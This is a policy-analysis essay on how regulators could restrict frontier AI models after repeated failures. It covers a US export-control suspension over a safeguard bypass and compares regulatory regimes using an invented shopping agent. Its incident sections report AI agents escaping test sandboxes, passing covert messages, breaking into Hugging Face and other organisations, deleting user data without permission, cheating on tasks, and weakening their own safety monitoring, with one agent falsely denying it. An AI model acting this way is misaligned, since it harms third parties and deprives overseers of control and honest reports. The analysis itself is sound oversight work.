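Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation in July, when he testified to a House committee. He said the suspension "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily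 strong. Strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw, so the two statements do not necessarily conflict. The department could resolve the question by publishing a summary of what CAISI found and when.

### Secrecy and speed

There are good reasons to act quickly and quietly against a danger like this. Publishing the details of a bypass would help attackers use it, and a long notice period would give them time to do so. Companies can also prolong a dispute, as Makena's maker did for years after the drug's trial failed. US law lets the health secretary suspend a drug before a hearing when waiting would be too dangerous, and a cyberattack could cause harm much faster than most drugs.

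Those reasons justify keeping the evidence from the public and holding the hearing afterwards, but not withholding an explanation from Anthropic, since Amazon had already told it about the bypass. Bank supervisors keep their findings secret from outsiders but give them to the bank in writing. If the Commerce Department also had intelligence about foreign hackers, it could have shown it to Anthropic staff with security clearances or to an independent reviewer.

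Four members of the House, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for much of the missing information. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Members of Congress, 2026), dated 18 June, they asked what "evidentiary thresholds" the department had applied, whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for the order and a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

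The government may also have had a reason unrelated to the bypass. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Anthropic had earlier given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos. After officials approved the list, the company told them it had added about 50 more. A dispute over this access could explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a way past Fable's safeguards is little reason to withdraw a version that never had most of them. But such a dispute is evidence about Anthropic's conduct, not about how well Fable's classifiers work. When California suspended Cruise's permits, it stated its concerns about the car and the company separately, so Cruise could answer both.

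### An export rule and a voluntary framework

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns exports for military intelligence use in certain countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick did not identify any such use, and his order covered foreigners from every country.

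Officials had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about computer chips for China, but never one this broad.

It is doubtful whether answering a prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible, since some answers might count as controlled technical information. But he also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical.

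Export law was also a poor fit for the danger. An American can misuse a bypass as easily as a foreigner can, and the order barred foreign engineers at Anthropic from using the model they might have helped to fix.

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It instructed agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also stated that the section on this system did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

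R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive imposed the system the president had disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but it is less clear that the directive legally conflicted with the executive order. The order's disclaimer covers only its own section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already had, so the order neither authorised nor prohibited the directive.

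Officials nevertheless complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The charge is odd because participation was voluntary and agencies had until August to design the system. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A developer that hears this will not see the review as truly voluntary. Perez records that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request, under protest.

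No court has ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company, sued on 23 June to have it struck down, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the suit ended after access returned. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the duty to give a licence holder notice and a chance to comply. An order that lasts less than three weeks will usually end before a judge can rule on it, so an automatic review afterwards would be a better safeguard than a right to sue. In July members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, but by October Congress had enacted no federal system for stopping AI models.

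### What Anthropic did to get the models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these users, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The more dangerous version returned first, but a model is easier to control when the developer knows who every user is. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

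By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The remaining failures could still matter, because an attacker with an independent 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying.

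Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic also promised the government it would look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards. These commitments may help with the next release, but most of them have little to do with whether Anthropic had fixed the fault in Fable 5.

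The terms of the return are hard to reconcile with the breadth of the order. Blocking one technique was not enough to make the model safe if the bypass revealed a general weakness in Fable's safeguards, and if the weakness was narrow enough for that fix to work, the government had less reason to take the whole model from everyone. CAISI may have tested the new safeguards against many other techniques, which would resolve the difficulty. But the department does not appear to have published the tests or the result it required, so another developer that received such a letter would not know what it had to prove to get its model back.

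## Repeated incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 over harm the department predicted. Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of the break-ins happened while the companies were testing agents with the usual safeguards switched off. The incidents are therefore strong evidence about how the companies run their tests, but weaker evidence about the products customers use.

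### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report published with it on 26 August give the fullest account. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and some agents reached the internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep many of them offline and separate from each other. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

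On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline the next day, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet through a flaw OpenAI had not known about, and they had set up a new way to exchange messages.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained internal credentials and limited private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

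A regulator should count 8 July as a recurrence, although OpenAI could fairly argue that the agents used a different flaw and so its repair of 5 July did not fail. The repair dealt only with the server. According to the company, the leaders handling the response did not know about the agents' messages, even though its own responders had identified them after the alert on 27 June. If a regulator counted only repeats of the same technical flaw, a company could fix one flaw after another without ever having a failed repair on its record.

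### What Anthropic found in its transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, Claude was supposed to find hidden information inside a simulation with no internet access. A mistake by Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left it connected to the internet, and Claude attacked real organisations. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

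Anthropic at first called this closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it attacked were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and found that Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the signs of a real target were clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now also blames the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let the task continue.

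The revised explanation is more credible than the first, partly because it reflects worse on Anthropic. It also means that closing the internet connection is no longer a sufficient repair. Doing so would prevent the same accident, but a model with these faults could still do harm elsewhere.

The company also discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

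### The record by December

The table puts the main incidents in the order they happened, as far as the companies have dated them.

| When | Incident | Reported harm | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Unauthorised access | Testing |
| April to July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 attacks one company in four runs | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of data, deleted records | Testing |
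| April to July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | The package runs on 15 systems, and Claude enters a security company's database | Testing |
| April to July 2026 | An internal Anthropic model enters a company's application, then stops | Unauthorised access | Testing |
| May 2026 | OpenAI models leave their test environment and interact with RubyGems, a software library service | Not specified | Testing |
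| June 2026 | An OpenAI agent breaches a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | Minor direct effects, according to the prime minister | Unclear |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Testing |
| July 2026 | Users report that GPT-5.6 deleted files and databases without permission | Lost data | Deployed product |
| Disclosed October 2026 | Two OpenAI agents weaken the company's safety monitoring | Reduced oversight | Unclear |

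OpenAI has published many more cases, including six in September under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total was 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them for months. The 19 may include some of the incidents in the table, so the two lists cannot be added together.

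The monitoring cases came four days later. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported that two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

### Failures in testing and failures in deployment

Permission to deploy concerns what a company offers to users, and a test can make a product look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test more than 100-fold. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

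These results are a good argument against withdrawing a product solely because its model failed a test without safeguards. But the companies produced the results themselves, after they knew what to look for. A 100-fold reduction in risk per session also may not be enough. If customers ran 1,000 times as many comparable sessions as the testers, they would still see ten times as many incidents.

Direct evidence from deployed products is more limited. The deletions are reported in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary of reports from several developers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public documents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR believes most of them occurred in real use, and 21 of the 24 come from Anthropic's own model reports. It warns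 that many public descriptions are too brief to grade confidently. A regulator could use these cases to decide what to investigate, but they would be a poor basis for revoking permission.

The model that attacked Hugging Face would have done the same harm whether or not it was for sale. The attack is therefore a reason to restrict how companies test agents, for example by forbidding hacking tests without live monitoring. Justifying restrictions on a product requires separate evidence that the fault persists with the product's safeguards in place.

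### Whether the incidents form a pattern

In August, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern." This caution was fair, especially since OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's search. The short gap between the disclosures is therefore not evidence of how often the companies' agents failed. More evidence followed in September, when Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a hacking test, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

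The immediate causes differ. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around their test, while Claude used a connection that people had left open. But in several incidents, agents kept working on tasks that they could not complete as intended. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, the internal Anthropic model could not reach its own, and the early Opus 4.6 had no way to abandon its task.

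Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. Neither company monitored these tests closely enough in real time. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

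Critics disagree about how much to blame the models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, thought the model had done what people asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Stamos but argues that reports of agents evading controls in other tests suggest a broader problem. The essay has the better argument, because instructions to hack cannot explain why agents also cheated on tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database, which Shepparton News describes in *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents*.

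Sorting the incidents by model is less informative. A model that OpenAI did not intend to release caused most of the damage at Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, also took part. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models. The company was initially somewhat reassured that the newest one had stopped when it recognised a real target. But when Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

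The order of failures and fixes is more informative about the companies. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case of a failure after an attempted fix. Anthropic did not know about any of its four incidents when they happened, so they show poor detection but not an inability to correct a known fault. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases came before the changes it announced in August. If the two monitoring cases came after those changes, they would matter especially, because OpenAI's plan relied heavily on monitoring.

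The evidence supports a pattern of failures in how both companies contained and monitored agents during tests. It also shows that OpenAI responded slowly to warnings, the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It does not yet show that either company is unable to offer agents safely to customers.

### What the companies have left out

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore covered the breach but not the missed warnings in May and June, which matter more for judging the company. Anthropic has promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and to employees, who will be allowed to share confidential information.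 This is better, though METR had not yet investigated when Anthropic described the arrangement.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, another critical essay, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees' reasoning. The first complaint is a little unfair, because OpenAI quoted the agents at length in an article it published the same day. The second is more serious, because outsiders still cannot tell why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

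*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a developer should name a person who can stop a dangerous activity and must answer for letting it continue. OpenAI had already announced a step toward this in August: responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could check whether responders follow this rule by asking how many of these alerts led to a pause.

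### The missing totals

The largest gap in the record is exposure, meaning how many runs gave an agent a real chance to cause an incident. Anthropic has published some totals, but dividing by the wrong one gives a misleading rate. Its first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. All four incidents involved seven runs, and dividing those by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search gives about one in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of those transcripts gave Claude little chance to attack anyone.

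The failure rate would be most useful if it were based only on runs in which an agent had a hacking task, could not complete it as intended and could reach real systems. Even the 141,006 runs include others. If only 1,000 of them met all three conditions, the failure rate would be one in 167.

Anthropic later recreated parts of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but these rates apply only once a model is in that situation. Before counting any safeguards, a 30 per cent rate would produce one failure in about 3.3 million customer sessions if one session in a million led to such a situation, or one in about 3,300 if one session in 1,000 did.

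OpenAI has disclosed even less of the information needed for such a calculation. It did not say how many agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, as Shepparton News pointed out. Without the total number of sessions, a regulator cannot calculate a rate from OpenAI's list of 19 cases or run a sequential test like the one for Bristol's surgeons. The regulator also cannot conclude that OpenAI's agents improved after June, since the company may have searched May and June more thoroughly. Comparing OpenAI's 19 cases with Anthropic's four would also be a mistake, because the companies searched different records and published cases by different criteria.

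*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident reports usually leave out the agent's reasoning and browsing history, which investigators need to find the cause. Developers have good privacy and security reasons not to publish all of this, but they could still give it to a regulator.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows the main steps towards restricting a model.

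| Step | What justifies it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, Article 90 | The Act's scientific panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk at EU level | The Commission may investigate |
| Request for information, Article 91 | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance | The company must supply documents and answers |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | The information is insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office or outside experts can examine the model |
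| Mitigation, Article 93 | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | The Commission can ask for new safeguards |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The Commission can ask the company to limit the model's sale or take it off the market |

A systemic risk is a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can start an evaluation without the alert described in Article 90. Article 93 only lets the Commission "request" measures, but it can fine a company that refuses.

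The European Commission's *Article 93* oddly sets a stricter written test for requesting a new safeguard than for requesting a model's withdrawal, which is the harsher measure. The Commission can request either only if it considers the measure necessary and appropriate. To request a safeguard, it must also first evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern.

The difference may be smaller in practice. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a company could challenge a withdrawal if a safeguard would have been enough. The Commission would also struggle to defend a withdrawal without an evaluation or similar evidence. Still, the article does not mention repeated failures or exposure, and it sets no test for returning a withdrawn model to the market.

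A company may be able to avoid a withdrawal. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. This resembles the orders that bank supervisors negotiate, and it would work only if someone checked whether the company had kept its promise.

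### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

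A formal investigation would first have to address the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the central legal issue. Lawyers who think the exemption applies can point out that the failures occurred in tests and that OpenAI never offered for sale the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

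The Commission argues that duties to control systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The test involved Hugging Face's real computers, but that phrase more naturally describes a test that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory than one that escapes from it.

The Commission has a stronger case where the same company sells a related model. It could then argue that the breach exposed poor risk assessment that also affects products on the market, and it would not need to treat the test itself as a sale. The link is more direct for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach and which customers were already using in July. Even then, the Commission could reasonably demand a withdrawal only if it showed that the danger remained with the product's safeguards in place.

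Withdrawing one model may also achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned Soares that a company could say it had shut the model down and moved to another. OpenAI has already restricted access to the internal model that did most of the damage. An order covering internet access and monitoring during tests would be more useful, if the Act allows one.

Another possible breach is simpler to prove. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report about the RubyGems incident in May. The Commission could prove this from its own files, much as California's vehicle regulator could prove that Pony.ai had not monitored its drivers' records. Failing to report one incident is a reason for a fine or closer supervision, but it would not by itself show that a model is unsafe.

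### Australia and the FRONTIER Act

The Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal in June. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported in November that the government was planning tougher action on AI. The government's anger is reasonable even if the harm was small, because for about three months it could not check what the agent had seen or changed. A rule requiring developers to notify victims promptly would address that failure more directly than a ban on OpenAI's products.

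The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. It would not require the developer to tell the victim. The term includes loss of control of a model, which would probably cover the Hugging Face breach. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The false denial in October might not qualify.

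After an incident, the department could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment by a licensed independent organisation. It could suspend or restrict the model only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger must also be present or impending.

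The bill does not require the harm to have happened already, so the department could argue that the Hugging Face breach was a sign of a much worse attack to come. But smaller incidents, however many, would not justify an order unless they showed that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill has no equivalent of the former OCC policy on persistent weaknesses, which allowed increasingly severe limits on a bank that repeatedly failed to fix known problems.

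The procedure is much better than the one the government used against Fable 5. An order could cover one use of a model or its internal use, and would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A first order would expire after at most 45 days. A developer that applied for a hearing within ten days would get a decision within 30 days of applying, and the government would have to show "adequate evidence". A final order would last 90 days, and the department could renew it only after a new finding.

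The bill does not define "adequate evidence", so the standard of proof remains open. It would make these orders the federal government's only way to restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk, which would prevent officials from using export law as they did in June. Because the bill would also stop states from imposing new reporting duties on developers, a weak federal rule could leave smaller incidents unreported to any government.

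### Whether punishment would discourage disclosure

Much of this record exists because companies searched for their own failures and published them. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet. If a regulator withdrew a model whenever its developer disclosed an incident, other developers would have good reason not to search their transcripts.

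Voluntary disclosure has not been reliable, though. OpenAI said nothing specific about agents' activity on a wiki until outside researchers reported it. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had considered the activity similar to misbehaviour it had already described, whereas it had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That was a reasonable explanation for some confusion, but the lack of a standard left OpenAI to decide which failures the public should know about. The company has since introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

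A regulator can encourage disclosure by punishing concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. A company that considers only money will disclose a failure when doing so costs less than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of being caught. If outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty must be more than five times the cost of disclosure. Better detection would allow a smaller penalty, so protecting whistleblowers and inspecting a sample of transcripts would help.

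If a failure shows that a capability is dangerous, the regulator should restrict it even if the company disclosed the failure itself. Leaving the capability available as a reward for honesty would put more people at risk. Prompt disclosure is a better reason to reduce a fine, or to trust the company's evidence when it asks the regulator to lift the restriction. The FDA had good reason to demand more evidence from Ranbaxy, which had supplied false data, than from a company that had reported its own mistakes.

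The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by keeping incident reports confidential and fining late reporters up to $1 million a day. A three-month delay could then cost up to about $90 million, which might still be less than the commercial damage from disclosure. The 72-hour reporting period would begin only when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Anthropic would have owed no report on its January incident until August, when it found the transcripts, and a company that never searched would owe none. To close that gap, the law would have to require developers to search their agents' records regularly and report how many they had searched.

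## How the rules compare, and how they would apply to an AI capability

Under the FRONTIER Act, smaller failures alone would not be enough to restrict a model, however many there were, while California's medical board can discipline a doctor for two negligent acts. The table compares these rules with the others described so far.

| Regime | What counts | Period | Exposure | Proof | Chance to fix | Interim power | Scope | Return |
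|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California medical board | One grossly negligent act, or two negligent ones | Usually seven years | None | Clear and convincing | Often probation | Suspension by a judge | One doctor | Completing probation |
| Bank supervisors (OCC) | Likely financial harm, or substantive violations | None set | None | "Objective facts and sound reasoning" | Usually before each step | Temporary order | Growth, an activity or the bank | "Substantial compliance" |
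| FDA data policy | More than one important error, or one act that amounts to a "practice" | None set | None | A significant question about the data | After reviews stop | Immediate halt to reviews | One site or the whole firm | Audit and inspection |
| FDA accelerated approval | One failed confirmatory study | The study | Patients in the study | Benefit not verified | Meeting and written appeal | Suspension for imminent hazard | One drug | New approval |
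| Meat inspectors (FSIS) | "Multiple or recurring" violations | None set | None | None stated | Three business days | Immediate suspension on listed grounds | One line or the plant | Conditions agreed with FSIS |
| California DMV | Broken rules, "unreasonable risk" or "imminent hazard" | None set | Miles reported, but no limit | None stated | 30 days' notice | Immediate order | Places, hours, fleet or permit | Data that satisfy the DMV |
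| FTC (Rite Aid order) | Missing precautions, with substantial injury likely | None set | None | Untested, because Rite Aid settled | None required | None used | One capability at one company | Five years, then regular tests |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risk | None set | None | "Necessary and appropriate" | Optional dialogue | Requests for safeguards | One model | None set |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | None set | None | "Adequate evidence" | Notice, unless urgent | Order of up to 45 days | One use or a model | Conditions in the order |

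Only accelerated drug approval fixes the amount of exposure in advance, because the confirmatory study has a planned number of patients. California's DMV collects mileage data but has no rule for using it. Under most of the other regimes, an authority has the same power to act after two failures in a hundred uses as after two in a million. These regimes rely on officials to account for the difference when they choose a sanction.

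Most rules that let an authority act quickly on thin evidence require it to justify that action soon afterwards. The FDA's open-ended halt on reviewing suspect data is the main exception.

### An invented shopping agent

The following record is invented. A company sells an AI agent, built on another firm's model, that shops online and pays with its users' saved cards. In six months the agent handles 40 million sessions and makes nine harmful purchases that users had not authorised, at an average cost of $2,000. Six of the nine happen because the agent treats a question about a product as an instruction to buy it. The company twice announces that it has fixed this defect.

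| Model version | Sessions | Harmful purchases | From the question defect | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 4 | 3 | Announces a fix |
| 2 | 14 million | 3 | 2 | Reports one purchase 45 days late, then announces a second fix |
| 3 | 10 million | 2 | 1 | Says it is investigating |

The fixes seem to have done little to reduce the risk. At version 1's failure rate, version 3 would have made 2.5 harmful purchases on average, and it made two. If the fixes had removed 90 per cent of the risk, the chance of two or more such purchases would have been only about 3 per cent.

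Under New York's licensing bill, if the agent counted as high-risk, the secretary of state could revoke the company's licence over the late report alone. The result would depend mostly on how seriously the secretary took the delay. A California medical board would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had been negligent at least twice. Nine bad purchases do not prove that, since careful companies also have bad outcomes. The board would learn more from the two fixes, and if the company had released both without testing them on the conversations that went wrong, it would probably order probation with an outside monitor. A British medical tribunal would look mainly at version 3, because it judges whether someone is unsafe at the date of the hearing.

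California's DMV would probably impose a restriction because the failures continued after the fixes, as it did when Waymo's cars kept entering freeway closures. Making the user confirm each purchase is the nearest equivalent to putting a person in the car. The FTC could reach the same result by asking why the company had not required confirmation from the start, and its absence would probably decide the case because the precaution takes so little to add.

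The meat inspectors' rule on "recurring" violations would plainly cover a defect that appeared in three versions, but an official would still have to decide whether to send the notice. Bank supervisors would probably send a private demand for correction, because the purchases did more than minimal harm to customers, but they would be unlikely to go further over $18,000 in losses. The OCC's former policy on persistent weaknesses would not have applied, despite the two failed fixes, because nobody had yet rated the company poorly or issued a formal order against it.

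Under the FDA's data policy, the late report would matter most. One late report may be a mistake, but a second would probably count as a pattern, and the regulator could then refuse to rely on the company's figures until someone had audited them. A regulator following the accelerated-approval model could withdraw permission only if it had set a limit beforehand, such as five harmful purchases in 40 million sessions.

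Nine purchases are neither a systemic nor a catastrophic risk, so the European Commission would have no case for withdrawing the model, and the Commerce Department would have none under the FRONTIER Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act expressly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents only when they involve high-risk systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act leaves the response to the Commission's discretion. A shopping agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so these provisions would not require any authority to act.

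The company would say that these were isolated failures. That argument often works because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, even good internal controls only reduce risk, so regulators find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. The defence is fair for the three purchases with other causes but poor for the question defect, which the company had identified and twice failed to remove. That failure justifies making users confirm each purchase, but not revoking permission, because confirmation would prevent most of the harm and leave users with a working service.

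### Whether a new version clears the record

If every version starts with a clean record, a company can avoid any limit by releasing new versions often. The invented company made nine harmful purchases, but it would never reach a limit of five per version. But if the record never clears, the company has less reason to replace a bad model with a good one.

A new version of an agent may behave differently, so old failures become weaker evidence about what the agent will do next. They are still good evidence about how the company tests its fixes and how quickly it notices that a fix has failed. A regulator should consider the whole record when judging the company. When judging the agent, it should give the old failures less weight as evidence about the new version accumulates.

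That evidence can take a long time to collect. Version 1 made one harmful purchase per 4 million sessions, so a new version would need about 12 million sessions without a failure before the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a 90 per cent reduction would take about 120 million such sessions. The company could get an answer sooner by replaying the conversations that went wrong, with the details changed, and counting how often the new version buys something. The regulator should keep some of the test conversations secret so the company cannot train the model to pass them.

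Saparning would let a regulator suspend an authorisation after a serious incident, when the supporting evidence proves inaccurate, or when a system changes beyond its approved scope. A new version could then prompt a fresh review instead of clearing the record of earlier failures. The scope would be hard to define because developers change AI products constantly. A new model would probably count as a change, but a reworded instruction to the old model might not, even though it can alter the agent's behaviour just as much.

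### One defect and a thousand failures

Suppose a faulty update makes the agent make a thousand unwanted purchases in an afternoon. A regulator should count all thousand purchases when measuring the harm, but only one fault when estimating how often the company releases serious faults. To judge how the company responds, the regulator should count the times the company knew of the fault and failed to stop it. That number may be zero if the company switched off purchasing within minutes of the first complaint.

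The invented record likewise contains nine harmful purchases, up to four separate faults and two failed repairs. If a statute refers only to "repeated failures", each side can argue for the count that helps its case. California's rule for doctors is better because it separates the original mistake from a later failure to reconsider it.

Companies can also describe causes as broadly or narrowly as suits them. If the regulator is counting faults, the shopping company could say that all nine purchases came from one fault, the agent misunderstanding its user. If the regulator is counting failed repairs, the company could say instead that "Would this fit in my hall?" and "Is this the best price?" exposed different bugs, so each fix worked and a new problem then appeared.

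A regulator can limit this by requiring the company to name the cause when it announces a fix, and holding the company to that description. If the first announcement said that the agent would no longer treat questions as orders, any later purchase prompted by a question counts as a failed repair, whatever the engineers find in the code. A company might respond by describing its fixes narrowly, but then it could not tell its users that the problem was solved.

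### Model supplier and product company

The product company should answer for the permission to offer the agent, because it chose the model and controls the checkout. This holds even if the company is right to blame the model for misreading users and the supplier is right to reply that the company gave the model a payment card and no confirmation step. The FTC treated Rite Aid in much the same way, although vendors had supplied the facial recognition software.

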